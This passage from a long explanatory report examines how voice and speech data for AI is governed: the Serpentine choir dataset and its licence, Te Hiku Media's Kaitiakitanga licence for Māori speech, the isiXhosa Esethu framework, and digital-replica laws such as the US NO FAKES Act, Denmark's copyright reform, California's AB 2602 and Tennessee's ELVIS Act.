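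This is stricter than the poll's apparent recommendation, because the Creative Commons terms apply to models but not to the recordings. A Creative Commons licence on the recordings would have let anyone share them, which two of the three opinion groups opposed. The stricter terms are consistent with those groups' wishes and also protect the soloists.

Companies must negotiate commercial use with the intermediary. They have to describe their purpose and the people involved, and the intermediary can refuse permission or attach conditions. The licence does not mention consulting the choirs. Two opinion groups opposed commercial use, so this is the decision singers would most want to vote on, but any right to vote would have to come from their own agreement with the intermediary.

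If the student breaks the terms, the licence ends automatically and she must delete every copy of the recordings. The licence does not require her to delete the model, although her permission to use it presumably ends too. Anyone who has already received the model under the Creative Commons licence can keep using it, because that licence cannot be revoked for people who follow its terms. The intermediary may therefore be unable to withdraw a model trained on the recordings, even though it can withdraw the recordings themselves.

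The licence also does not restrict anything a person could lawfully do without permission. UK law lets researchers copy works for non-commercial computer analysis if they already have lawful access to them, and the licence would not override this exception. The intermediary therefore has less control over academic research than over businesses.

The licence requires users to follow a code of conduct, but version 1.0 has only the placeholder "[URL]" where the link should be. The code is supposed to specify how to credit the choirs, which was the singers' most popular request. The dataset card partly fills the gap with a citation that names all 15 choirs. It names no individual singers, although a third of respondents were interested in personal credit.

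### Why "trust" has quotation marks

Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper*, by Victoria Ivanova and Jennifer Ding, presented the project's findings in February 2025. Before the exhibition, the plan was to appoint a data trustee to represent the singers and license their data to AI developers, as Artnet News' *The Cultural Sector Can Shape A.I. for Public Good* reported. The project materials still include a job description for a "Data Trustee", but Ding's title was data steward. The rights ended up with a company acting under contracts, so the quotation marks around "Trust" in the paper's title are apt. The subtitle describes the result as a prototype intermediary for galleries, libraries, archives and museums.

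The difference would matter most to a singer in a dispute. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* that directors of an ordinary British company owe their duties to the company itself, even if it has social aims. A chorister could sue the intermediary for breaking the Performance Rights Agreement. But if the agreement left a decision to the company's judgement, she could not complain that the directors had failed to show her undivided loyalty. A trustee would owe her that loyalty even if the documents did not mention it.

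The intermediary was not very independent, either. The Serpentine commissioned the artwork, exhibited it, compiled the dataset and supplied the company that licenses it. The gallery's interests mostly match the singers', but they could diverge if a company that wanted the recordings offered to sponsor the gallery. The singers also had no competing trust to move to, though Delacroix and Lawrence saw a choice of trusts as an important part of their proposal.

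The arrangement had several advantages. The Serpentine is a public art institution that doesn't sell AI models, the choirs already knew the people involved, and an existing company could sign contracts straight away. An independent trust for one dataset with no obvious income would have been expensive to set up, and there might have been nobody to run it after the exhibition.

Even without a trust, the project used a lot of skilled labour. Ding and colleagues describe a team of curators, legal experts and the data steward, with advice from two law firms and research support from King's College London and the non-profit RadicalxChange. Public research money and the Alan Turing Institute helped support Ding's work. Ding and colleagues do not give a total for all this, but they ask how datasets with many more contributors could get the same attention, and suggest combining human intermediaries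 with automated tools. A developer that needs a million speakers could not hold video calls with all of them, though it might deal with a few thousand groups like these choirs.

Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the Serpentine's project page, names participatory decision-making and legal constraints as particular challenges. The poll illustrates the first challenge. Only 37 people voted on who should be able to use the choirs' recordings, even though the choirs met regularly, had a paid steward and had just taken part in an unusual project together.

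### Downloads and payments

The first public release was a 5.8-gigabyte compressed preview. A copy of the dataset card from May 2025 lists it as available and both complete versions as unavailable. Users had to share their contact details and accept a non-commercial licence before downloading the preview. The page recorded 21 downloads in the previous month, so some people had probably accepted the licence. The page does not identify them, and they may not have trained a model on the data.

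No company appears to have announced a commercial licence. The choirs can easily keep strict terms when nobody is offering them money to relax them, so their bargaining power has not had a real test.

It is also unclear whether the singers have received any money. Ding and colleagues list compensation among the terms of the Performance Rights Agreement, but give no rate or method for dividing it. The non-commercial licence includes no fee terms, and if non-commercial use is free, it produces nothing to share. If a company paid £10,000 and the intermediary passed on all of it, an equal split would give 400 singers £25 each or 15 choirs about £667 each. Paying the choirs would be simpler and would match the singers' preference for group credit, but Ding and colleagues do not report asking the singers whether they would rather be paid individually or through their choirs.

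The dataset has also grown since the poll, and includes a public performance that closed the exhibition. In June 2025, visitors could register to sing from the songbook with London Contemporary Voices and add to the dataset if they first signed a rights agreement, according to SXSW London's *Holly Herndon Ai Choral Dataset Recording* (2025). These singers could accept or refuse the terms, but had not taken part in the original survey or poll that helped shape them. Any group that keeps recruiting will face this problem unless it periodically consults its members again.

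### The Data Trusts Initiative's pilots

The Serpentine's team took inspiration from the Data Trusts Initiative, which had funded three pilot projects to put the idea into practice. The first two began in March 2022, according to Gardner (2022). The organisers of one planned to spend a year setting up a trust for data about the community in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon (Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place*, 2022). The other was attached to Born in Scotland, a study that collects health and social data on pregnant women and their children. This pilot aimed to explore how a trust could give participants, including young people, a voice (University of Edinburgh's *Born in Scotland Data Trust*). Neither pilot appears to have announced a working trust.

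The third pilot, on patient records, has the most detailed published results. In May 2021 the National Health Service (NHS) in England announced a new system for collecting data from family doctors, which would include patients unless they objected. More than a million people opted out within a month, leading the NHS to pause the programme. Devaney (2023), who led the pilot, put the total withholding their NHS data at three million people. She warned that research could become biased if some groups opted out more than others. The opt-out rate was 7% in London and 4% in the North East and Yorkshire.

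Her team wanted to know whether a data trust would persuade these people to share. They surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups with a total of 22 participants. Most people were willing to help medical research but distrusted private companies that might profit from their records. They wanted to know who would use the data and for what, and to have some control over it. One participant thought the trust's board should consist mostly of patients. Others worried that the trust would become another isolated body, or that its trustees would be too compliant.

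These participants were not chosen at random either. They were recruited through a patients' association newsletter, and at least ten had a professional or voluntary connection with health or care. Like the choirs' poll, the results are more useful for understanding objections than for measuring them.

Redhead and colleagues proposed a structure for a trust but did not set out to create a working one. The trust would be a charitable incorporated organisation, a type of charity that can sign contracts in its own name. Patients and doctors could be voting members, and the charity could exclude drug companies from membership. The trustees would have to act for the charity's purposes and not for profit, which addresses the patients' main worry.

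However, a charity has to benefit the public, so its trustees could not put the people who supplied the data ahead of everyone else. This suits patients who want to help the health service, but it would suit singers less well if their main aim was to get paid, or to keep their voices out of models that many other people would find useful.

In a second phase, the team built a website where patients could set conditions on the use of their records, and tested it with two more focus groups, who broadly supported it. The University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* describes poor understanding of health data as the biggest obstacle. People would need a lot of education to use the controls well. Ding had addressed the same problem in her online meetings, where she could explain a single dataset to singers who remembered making it.

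Unlike the patient pilot, the choir project produced a dataset and a licence that people could use. But its task was easier, because the singers made their recordings for this purpose and one institution held all the recordings. Patient records are spread across thousands of doctors' practices, each of which is legally responsible for its own data and would have to cooperate with a trust.

But patients had bargaining power that the singers lacked. The health service needed nearly everyone's records and could not get them elsewhere, so patients' opt-outs halted a national programme even though no trust organised them. A developer who dislikes the 15 choirs' terms can record another choir instead.

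## Te Hiku Media and the licence for Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a radio station and online broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has an archive that includes recordings of Māori speakers born before 1930. These are harder for developers to replace than a choir's recordings, because it is almost too late to make new ones. Five Māori tribes jointly own the station, which looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from.

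Te Hiku has used the archive to train a speech-to-text model. The model doesn't generate voices, so the speakers' main concern is who may train on their speech and who benefits.

### Collecting 300 hours in ten days

New Zealand's government suppressed the Māori language for decades. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that about 71,000 people, roughly 1.5% of the population, now speak it very well. Te Hiku went on air in 1990 and broadcast interviews with elders so that others could learn from how they spoke. It put its recordings online because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the region, according to the station's own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022). The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the native-speaker audio at 3,500 hours. Te Hiku also wanted transcripts, but typing them by hand was slow.

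A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts, which the archive mostly lacked. Te Hiku first asked elders to read phrases aloud at the station, then opened the task to everyone through a website. Keoni Mahelona, its chief technology officer, told the Northern Advocate soon after the launch that a good model would need about 200 hours of recordings. At that point, 400 users had recorded one hour between them. In a ten-day campaign in 2018, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases and supplied more than 300 hours of recordings, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

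Te Hiku trained its first recogniser on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. Developers usually measure such models by word error rate, which is the number of words the model substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew to about 5,000 hours. The team also changed the model's design, so the extra data does not account for all of the improvement.

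The team does not release a model just because its error rate falls. Many northern speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo*, "to listen". One new version had a lower error rate but began to misspell such words, and sometimes split them into nonsense. Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release it, though an outside company might well have done so because of the better score. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as the letter h. They fixed the problem partly by adding about 90 hours of speech from the public campaign, which had attracted speakers with many regional accents.

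### Guardianship and the licence

Te Hiku describes itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings and does not claim to own them. Under *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, the guardian of something has duties both to the living and to the ancestors it came from. Te Hiku follows *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols, in deciding who may use the recordings.

This is one form of Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about themselves. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* bases it on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. The Treaty upholds Māori authority over *taonga* (treasures), and New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as one. But no statute extends this recognition to Māori data, and the country's Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy, as Kukutai (2024) points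 out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, so Te Hiku relies on a licence.

The Kaitiakitanga licence has several versions, for recordings, apps and the Papa Reo API, through which other developers' software can use Te Hiku's speech models. They deal with four matters:

- **Who may apply.** Anyone can ask. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* offers access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. With a small team, Te Hiku gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them, according to its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023).
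- **What they may do.** An approved developer can build the speech tools into an app, for example. Users of Kaituhi, the transcription service, remain guardians of whatever they upload.
- **Who benefits.** Any benefit from the data must return to the people it came from, and Te Hiku reinvests it in reviving the language.
- **What Te Hiku refuses.** Developers must sign a binding agreement not to use the API for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building Māori datasets. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* likewise forbids using transcripts to build language models. Without this rule, a company could obtain a Māori training set by transcribing thousands of hours of audio through the service.

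The Kaitiakitanga licence gives nobody an automatic right to the recordings, whereas an open-source licence normally lets anyone copy, change and sell the work for any purpose. Te Hiku also calls it a "living license" that Te Hiku will change as it sees fit, so a developer who plans a product around the API has less certainty than one who uses open-source software. Other bodies need Te Hiku's approval to adopt the licence. A government design lab has that approval, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, so the licence now covers some material that Te Hiku did not collect.

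The licence also differs from individual consent. Suppose a woman practises her Māori with Rongo, Te Hiku's pronunciation app. Her recordings stay on her phone unless she chooses to share them. If she does, the Te Hiku Media licence for Rongo makes the station guardian of the recordings and allows it to use them to improve its models. From then on, Te Hiku decides what happens to them. In contrast, a producer must get a Hollywood actor's consent again before using the actor's replica in a new film.

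The archive depends even more on collective authority, because much of it would be unusable if each speaker had to consent. Elders who gave radio interviews in the 1990s could hardly have agreed to have their voices train a speech recogniser, and many have since died. Te Hiku's authority to use their recordings comes from its tribal owners and from living elders, who met in May 2013 and passed two resolutions that set the station's digital direction.

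### Turning companies away

Companies also wanted the campaign's recordings. *Power to the People?* (2022), a study of public participation in AI, reports that the community had to act explicitly to keep corporations from getting them. In slides for a talk, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) wrote that Te Hiku refuses such companies because they would profit from the data while Māori would have "the privilege of being 'saved'". Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, made a similar argument in November 2026. She said that giving data to entities that "don't care about us" would send its value out of the community.

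Te Hiku could afford to turn down buyers partly because it had public money. A government fund for the Māori language paid for the first recogniser, and a research ministry has supported the work since 2019. Mahelona also credits a Treaty claim over the radio spectrum used for 4G phones. A community without such funding would find it harder to refuse.

The refusal covers only data, and Te Hiku does use outside technology. It built its first model with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla, and later moved to free software from NVIDIA. Yet Mahelona compares Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of donated speech, to museums that took Indigenous artefacts. A critic could call this one-sided. Te Hiku would presumably answer that programmers chose to give their code away, while the speech of dead elders belongs to a community that has not chosen to give it away.

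### Whisper learned Māori anyway

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its ten-day campaign. OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's archive, so it never had to accept the licence.

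Members of Te Hiku's team responded with an essay, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data and "who gave them access to it". OpenAI published the model but not the training recordings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the recordings include Te Hiku's online broadcasts or how many of the 1,381 hours are actually Māori.

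A user of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, asked for a version of Whisper retrained without Māori. The exchange, in mmitchell's *Māori language governance & removal*, shows that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because no one else had the training data. Another participant suggested blocking the marker that sets Whisper to transcribe in Māori. That would stop one copy from producing Māori text, but the model would still have learned from the recordings, and anyone could download an unblocked copy.

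Māori transcription is now an ordinary commercial product. AssemblyAI lists it among 99 languages, at $0.15 to $0.21 per hour of audio. At those prices, transcribing 3,500 hours would cost $525 to $735. To use the service, Te Hiku would have to upload its archive to an outside company. AssemblyAI's language page gives no accuracy figure for Māori.

Current general models' ability in Māori is hard to judge because results depend on the test. FLEURS, a common test, uses sentences translated from English Wikipedia articles. Duncan and colleagues found that its Māori part had only four speakers, two with poor pronunciation, and contained beginners' grammatical mistakes. They made their own test, Te Taumata, with 37 speakers and natural conversation, and treated four native speakers born before 1930 as the most important. As Te Hiku's model improved on those elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS.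 A general model could therefore score well on FLEURS and still struggle with the speech that matters most to Te Hiku.

Te Hiku's model is also much smaller than Whisper's large versions, with 120 million parameters to their 1,550 million, which makes it cheaper to run. Te Hiku does not share Te Taumata, and there appears to be no public comparison of the leading 2026 models on Māori.

### The Esethu framework

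Te Hiku judges requests by their purpose, while a South African project makes foreign companies pay. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's licence for speech in isiXhosa, which has about 8 million native speakers but only around 61 hours of publicly available speech data. The AI company Lelapa AI and the transcription company Way With Words led the work, which drew partly on Māori licences.

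Researchers may use the data free of charge under the same kind of non-commercial Creative Commons licence that the choirs' terms require for published models. Companies need a separate commercial licence, which they must pay for unless they are registered and headquartered in an African country or have mostly African shareholders. A Nigerian company can therefore profit from isiXhosa speech without paying isiXhosa speakers. The exemption exists because the licence is meant to support the African technology industry as well as the language community.

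| | Typical open-source licence | Kaitiakitanga licence | Esethu licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Anyone | Te Hiku decides | Anyone, if non-commercial |
| Commercial use | Anyone | Te Hiku decides | By agreement, free for African companies |
| Where the benefit goes | Wherever users take it | To the source community and its language | Into recording more speech |

The first dataset has ten hours of speech from eight paid speakers, who read articles from a government magazine. Rajab and colleagues used it to fine-tune a general speech recogniser from Meta, and the word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people. IsiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so one wrong letter can make a long word count as an error. The character error rate fell from 6.6% to 5.2%. The result suggests that even a few hours of good recordings are useful,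 though a transcript with nearly a third of its words wrong would still need a lot of correction.

All income from commercial licences must pay for more speech data, in isiXhosa or another African language the partners agree on, which should give speakers more paid work. Rajab and colleagues project that the dataset could grow from 10 to 893 hours in a year, but under their stated assumptions the income would pay for only about 1.6 more hours at the original cost per hour. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and rises by 20% each quarter. Over a year this comes to 3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) = 16.1% of the original cost.

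### Do restrictive licences hold small languages back?

Supporters of open data can cite *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, which found that the model's accuracy in each language largely followed the hours of training data. If Te Hiku published its 5,000 hours, any developer could improve Māori transcription, including in products Te Hiku has no time to build, and speakers would get better captions and phone assistants sooner. Te Hiku also acknowledges in its written history that communities which withhold knowledge to protect it may end up keeping it from their own people.

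Te Hiku replies that open data mostly helps those who already have the money and computers to exploit it. A large company could train on the archive and sell Māori services back to Māori, taking work from local developers who might have built them. Te Hiku also argues that data quality matters more than quantity. A newer project by the researchers Keegan and Eng supports this. They made a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, although developers usually recommend hundreds. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech’s values* (2026), and it can run offline on a single computer.

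Trust may be the best argument for the licence. Te Hiku attributes its success in collecting speech to the community's trust in it as a guardian. If some of the 2,500 volunteers would have refused to record for a public dataset, Te Hiku would have collected less data under an open licence. Nobody ran the same campaign under an open licence, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The licence has probably slowed some outside research, since scientists cannot freely download the archive or the test. It does not seem to have slowed Te Hiku, which produced a working recogniser years before Whisper. Withholding data to protect local developers becomes harder to justify as general models improve without it, but the case for protecting elders' stories and private knowledge does not depend on how good those models are.

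### Who speaks for Māori speakers

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) advises developers to follow the guidance of communities that seek control of their language data. That is hard when community members disagree. Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, but people all over New Zealand speak Māori, and many contributed to the campaign. The licences for its apps give contributors no vote and describe no appeal process. In this respect they resemble the choirs' arrangement, in which a company holds the rights under contract. But Te Hiku's tribal owners give it a stronger claim to represent the people in its archive.

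Māori experts also disagree about who should hold the rights. Taiuru (2021), in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, argues that discussions of data sovereignty have usually ignored traditional Māori models of property. He proposed five alternative licences, based on Te Hiku's, that recognise families, sub-tribes, tribes and *marae* (communal meeting places) as possible rights holders. His approach would let a family decide whether a grandmother's interview could be used, even if her tribe wanted to use it. Anyone who wanted to train on thousands of interviews would have more negotiations to conduct. An audiovisual archive whose policy appears on Scoop also accepts individuals, families, tribes and legal bodies as guardians if they can show a connection to the material, though recognising several guardians does not settle which of them prevails in a dispute.

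People who disagree with Te Hiku can still record for a university or a company, because the licence controls only Te Hiku's copies of their recordings. Tribal radio stations can also make their own decisions. New Zealand had 21 of them in 2021, and each controls its own material on Whare Kōrero, the app Te Hiku built for them to share. The stations would all have to agree only if someone wanted to train a national speech recogniser on all their archives. If one refused, the model would probably recognise that region's speakers less accurately.

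## Legal rights in one's own voice and face

OpenAI never had to accept Te Hiku's licence, because it got its Māori recordings elsewhere. Union agreements also bind only those who sign them, and a stranger who clones an actor's voice at home usually hasn't. A statute binds people without their agreement, and it can also protect someone who has no union, agent or licensing platform, such as a teacher whose pupils make a fake video of her.

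Most of the new laws give people a right over replicas of themselves, enforceable against anybody. California's AB 2602 instead regulates the contracts in which people give permission for replicas.

### The NO FAKES Act

The current NO FAKES Act would create a US federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Sixteen senators, eight from each main party, introduced it as S. 4591 on 20 May 2026. Manatt counts this as the proposal's fourth appearance in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill and approved it unanimously on 18 June.

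The committee's version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), gives the right to every individual, famous or not. It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. It must depict a performance the person never gave, or one they gave whose fundamental character has been changed. Ordinary remixing and remastering by the copyright holder do not count. The definition does not depend on the person's name, so selling a recognisable voice under an invented name would not avoid the Act.

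The first of two ways to break the Act is to make an unauthorised replica available to the public. Creating one and keeping it private is not a violation. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, said that AI should not "give scammers and online predators a free pass", according to her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). But this rule may not cover a fraudster who uses a voice clone in a private phone call, and the victim would then have to rely on fraud law.

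The other violation is to distribute a product made for copying specific people without permission. A product qualifies if it is designed mainly for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller promotes it for that purpose. A person who publishes a model fine-tuned on one named singer would probably be liable, but the developers of a general cloning program such as ZONOS3-Mini would not, even if thousands of people misused it. OpenAI's promise to Bryan Cranston probably went further than the Act would have, because the Act does not require the developer of a general video generator to block him in advance.

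The committee also considered designed voices that happen to sound like a real person. The publisher is not liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person either is not publicly known or has a voice with no commercial value. A studio is therefore safe if its synthetic happens to resemble an unknown accountant, but it cannot use coincidence as a defence if the synthetic resembles a film star.

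#### Limits on licences

A living person can license the right but cannot sell it outright. The committee added that creditors cannot take it either, for example in a bankruptcy. This protects an actor who goes bankrupt but doesn't address a company that goes bankrupt while holding an actor's recordings, as Lovo did.

| | Adult | Person under 18 | Dead person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest licence | 10 years | 5 years, ending at 18 | Until the right ends |
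| Who signs | The adult in person | The young person or a representative | The right holder or a representative |
| Specific description of intended uses | Required | Required | Required |
| Court approval | No | Required | No |

If American law had applied, these limits would have changed the contract that British agents objected to in June 2026. A studio could have licensed a six-year-old's voice only until the child was 11, and would have needed a court to approve the licence and any renewal. It could have kept showing existing episodes after that, because the Act lets people keep using finished works within the terms of an expired licence.

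A licence governed by a collective agreement that "addresses digital replicas" is exempt from these limits, including the five-year limit and the requirement of court approval for children. Under the Hollywood contract, the union's terms on consent would therefore replace the statute's. This makes sense where a union has bargained for detailed protection, and it saves producers from following two sets of rules. However, the Act does not require the union's terms to be as good as the statutory ones, so a union that accepted one weak clause on replicas could leave its members with less protection than people who have no union.

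Standard online terms might not meet the test. A contributor to ElevenLabs' Voice Library lets customers generate speech in the contributor's voice from almost any text, and a court could doubt that terms this broad give a "reasonably specific description" of the uses. The company would have time to rewrite its terms, since the Act would apply only to contracts made after it became law.

#### Rights after death

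Heirs get the right automatically for 10 years after the person's death. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. To renew, they must file a notice with the Copyright Office and swear that this use took place.

The committee made renewal much easier for performers' families. Keeping an old film or song on sale now counts as public use, so James Earl Jones's heirs could probably renew his right twelve times, until 2094, without licensing any new replicas. A bricklayer's family would normally lose the right after ten years. The estates of people who died long ago could also register, within 90 days of the Act taking effect. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate could do so if it showed recent use, but its right would end by 2038, 70 years after his death.

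#### What platforms must do

Removal is the part of the Act that most people would use, and Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) begins with it. Suppose an advertiser uploads a commercial to a video site that uses a clone of a narrator's voice. The narrator sends the site a signed notice that identifies her and the clip, and states in good faith that she did not authorise it and that no exception applies. The site must then remove the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and notify both her and the advertiser.

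The platform must also remove later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint. The fingerprint identifies only that clip, so the narrator would have to send another notice for a new sentence in the same cloned voice. Platforms have no general duty to search for replicas.

The uploader can dispute the removal. Manatt notes that the 2026 bill was the first version with a formal procedure for this. The platform may restore the material after at least 14 days unless the person depicted sues, but it does not have to.

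#### What a violation costs

Suppose the advertiser made three commercials with the narrator's cloned voice, knowing that she had never agreed. A company that does not run an online service owes either $25,000 for each work or the narrator's actual losses plus the company's profits from the clone, whichever is more. For three commercials, the fixed amount is 3 × $25,000 = $75,000. If she would have charged $2,000 per commercial and the company made $30,000 from the clone, her losses plus its profits are 3 × $2,000 + $30,000 = $36,000, so she gets $75,000. The court must also order the company to pay her reasonable legal fees.

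The video site owes nothing if it removes the commercials after her notice. If it ignores the notice but has otherwise tried in good faith to meet its duties, it owes at least another $75,000. A site that made no such effort owes $5,000 for every display or copy, up to $750,000 per commercial, or $2.25 million for all three. It would reach the limit for each commercial after 150 displays or copies.

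Fixed damages and awards of legal fees would have helped Paul Lehrman in his lawsuit against Lovo, as would the longer time limit. A claimant would have three years from when they discovered the replica, or should have discovered it, whereas New York's law gives one year from publication. But even a claimant who won a large award would collect little from a company with no money.

#### The bill in December 2026

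On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, did so, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Senate's leaders could still schedule debate and a vote in the usual way, but there is little time for that at the end of a session. There appear to be no reports of a later vote in either chamber, so the bill was still pending in early December.

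The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and the committee's approval lapses with it. The sponsors would have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress, as they did in 2025 after the 2024 version failed.

In June, Blackburn was also negotiating with the White House over a package that would override some state AI laws and include NO FAKES and online safety rules for children, according to ArcaMax. The larger package might get past one objector, but it would make the rights of people like the narrator depend on an argument about how far Congress should override the states.

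### The Danish copyright reform

Denmark's proposal began with a cross-party agreement in June 2025. According to a Ministry of Culture document, the three governing parties and six others agreed to amend the Copyright Act to protect the general population against realistic digital imitations, and artists against imitations of their performances.

The general protection prohibits sharing a realistic, digitally generated imitation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their voice or appearance, without their consent. Like NO FAKES, it restricts only sharing, so a person can make an imitation and keep it. The protection for artists also covers performances, so a singer could object to a generated copy of her performance of a song as well as to a copy of her voice.

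Under the 2025 draft, both protections would last for 50 years after death. Heirs would not have to prove any commercial use, so an ordinary person's family would be better protected in Denmark than in the United States. The American bill allows up to 70 years, which could give a film star's estate longer protection.

The draft's two protections also treated foreigners differently. Anyone in the world could use the general protection, according to an unofficial translation in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025). The protection for performances covered only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area, according to the Danish Parliament's copy. In Denmark, a Hollywood actor could therefore have demanded the removal of a clip that copied his face, but might have had no claim over a copied performance.

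#### Satire and enforcement

Satire, parody and political or social criticism remain legal unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, has admitted that this rule will be difficult to apply. Somebody turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She said that such a video still felt like a violation and misled people, even with a satire label at the end. She expects the courts to decide when satire is genuine and when it is an excuse, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

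The minister mainly wants to make social media companies remove illegal imitations quickly. Otherwise, people would have to go to court themselves. Under the earlier draft, courts could order someone to remove or destroy a copy and to compensate an artist, but the draft included no criminal penalty, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. Danish copyright law has no fixed minimum award like the American bill's $5,000 or $25,000 per work, so claimants would have to show what the use was worth or what harm it did. This favours people who already sell their likeness. For most others, removing the imitation would matter more than the money.

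#### Three starting dates

The law is not in force, although some reports gave start dates that have now passed. The first draft was due to take effect on 31 March 2026. The European Commission issued an opinion on it on 3 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Denmark*. A later draft moved the start to 1 July 2026.

Stampe introduced a new bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year. Her party, Radikale Venstre, supported the original agreement from outside the government. As of 5 December, there appear to be no reports of a final vote. Nine parties backed the idea in 2025, so the bill has a good chance of passing, though its start date could be delayed for a third time.

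### California and Tennessee

While Congress and the Danish parliament were still debating, some US states had already acted. California's AB 2602, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to contracts for personal or professional services. It makes a clause on digital replicas unenforceable if all of these conditions are met:

- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
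- It has no reasonably specific description of the intended uses. (The law excuses this if the uses fit the contract and keep the fundamental character of the recorded work.)
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a document the person signed or initialled, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

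AB 2602 blocks a clause only when every condition is met, which limits the number of contracts it affects. In October 2026, Equity warned its members about a video game job in which the publisher wanted all rights in the performer's voice forever. If a Californian actor signed such a contract without a lawyer or a union, the publisher probably could not enforce the clause to generate her lines for a sequel. If the contract named the sequel and described what the clone would say in it, the clause would stand even if she had no adviser and a very low fee, because the law is aimed at undisclosed uses and does not regulate fees. A vague clause could also stand if her lawyer had negotiated it properly.

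The rest of the contract remains valid. The law binds only the parties to the contract, so an actor who finds her voice in a stranger's podcast needs to rely on a different law.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, added voice to a state law that already protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. It covers both real and simulated voices if listeners can readily identify the person. It also lets people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Record companies can enforce the right for artists signed exclusively to them. As in the federal bill, the right lasts for 10 years after death, and longer if commercial use continues.

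NO FAKES would override state claims over replicas in expressive works such as films and songs, except claims under laws that existed on 2 January 2025. That exception would cover the ELVIS Act and, by one day, AB 2602. AB 2602 would probably not conflict with the federal bill anyway, because it governs the validity of contracts.

### The risk to free expression

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes NO FAKES. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of replicas.

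The bill has many exceptions, so the danger comes mainly from the removal procedure. The bill allows replicas in news and sports reporting where they are relevant to the story, in documentaries and biographical works that are not presented as authentic recordings, and in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas, and labelling a video as AI-generated is not a defence.

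A platform that receives a notice, however, is poorly placed to judge whether a video is satire. Removing the video costs it almost nothing, while leaving it up could cost $25,000 or more. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believes a clip is not a replica at all. This limit does not cover a platform that accepts a clip is a replica but reasonably, and wrongly, believes it is a parody.

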